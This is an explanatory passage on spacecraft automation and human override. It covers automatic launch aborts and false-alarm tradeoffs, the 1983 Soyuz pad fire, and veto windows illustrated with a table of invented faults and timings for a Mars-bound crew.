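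They do show that astronauts can fit practice into a flight. Suppose each astronaut on a six-month trip to Mars practiced one emergency skill for an hour a week. On the space station's schedule of six and a half hours of work a day, five days a week, this would take about 3% of their working time. Ten such skills, from flying to fighting a fire to diagnosing a cooling loop, would take about 31%. Staying ready to override one system would therefore take little time, but staying ready to override all of them would take so much that a small crew would have to divide the skills or choose among them.

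### Decisions too fast for people

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to override them. A rocket that is breaking up can destroy the capsule within seconds or less, and a person needs at least a second or two to notice an unfamiliar signal, understand it and act. NASA therefore requires automatic launch aborts.

A machine that acts this fast will sometimes act on a false alarm. Designers accept this, and an invented example shows why. Suppose a launch abort kills the crew one time in 50, and staying on a failing rocket kills them nine times in ten. If a fraction p of the alarms are real, staying carries a risk of 0.9 × p, and aborting carries a risk of 0.02. Aborting is safer whenever p is above 0.02 ÷ 0.9, or about one in 45. With these numbers, the machine should abort even if most of its alarms are false, although some missions will be lost unnecessarily.

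How dangerous a false alarm is depends on whether the crew has a safe place to go. A capsule that leaves its rocket lands on Earth within minutes, but a ship halfway to Mars has no refuge nearby, so a false alarm that made it burn its fuel could be as deadly as a real fault.

Automatic aborts can also fail. In September 1983 a fire broke out under a Soyuz rocket on the launch pad and burned through the wiring that should have triggered the escape system. The two cosmonauts had no way to trigger it themselves, and controllers did it by radio seconds before the rocket exploded. NASA's standard lets both the crew and the ground start an abort, because people will probably have more data than the automatic system.

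The crew can still overrule a split-second system if they do so before it acts. On Challenger, the crew switched off the automatic shutdown before the second engine reached its limit. This kind of override is possible only if someone has already worked out that a sensor is failing, and it removes the protection against a real fault while it is in effect.

For slower faults, designers can use a veto window, which is how two of the middle levels on the eight-level scale of automation work. The software announces what it is about to do and waits. If nobody objects in time, it acts. The longest safe window is

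time to effect − time to detect the fault − time for the action to work.

The table uses invented faults. It assumes an astronaut needs one minute to judge a warning, while controllers need ten minutes plus the signal's round trip of 6 to 45 minutes.

| Fault | Time to effect | Detecting and acting | Longest window | Who could veto near Mars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket breaking up | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds | Nobody |
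| Thruster stuck open | 2 minutes | 20 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds | The crew |
| Slow cabin leak | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | The crew; Earth only when Mars is near |
| Cooling loop getting too cold | 3 hours | 10 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes | The crew, or Earth at any distance |

Earth loses its veto over the cooling loop too during a solar blackout.

A veto window also lets the software act when nobody answers, which is dangerous if the alarm is false and the crew is busy elsewhere. If the software needs approval, it does nothing without an answer, even when the crew is unconscious and the cabin is leaking. The better default depends on which mistake the crew could recover from. It makes sense for the software to go ahead without an answer when closing a valve that someone can reopen, but to wait before venting oxygen that nobody can replace.

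While the software waits for the crew to object, the fault continues to develop. Designers can limit the harm by having the software take easily reversed steps at once and giving people time to consider the rest. During the false ammonia alarm on the space station in 2015, software immediately shut off the ventilation, which was easy to undo, and left people to decide what to do with the module. In a cabin leak, the software could immediately close the hatches confirmed to be clear, then give the crew most of the 25 minutes to object before it permanently shut down a module.
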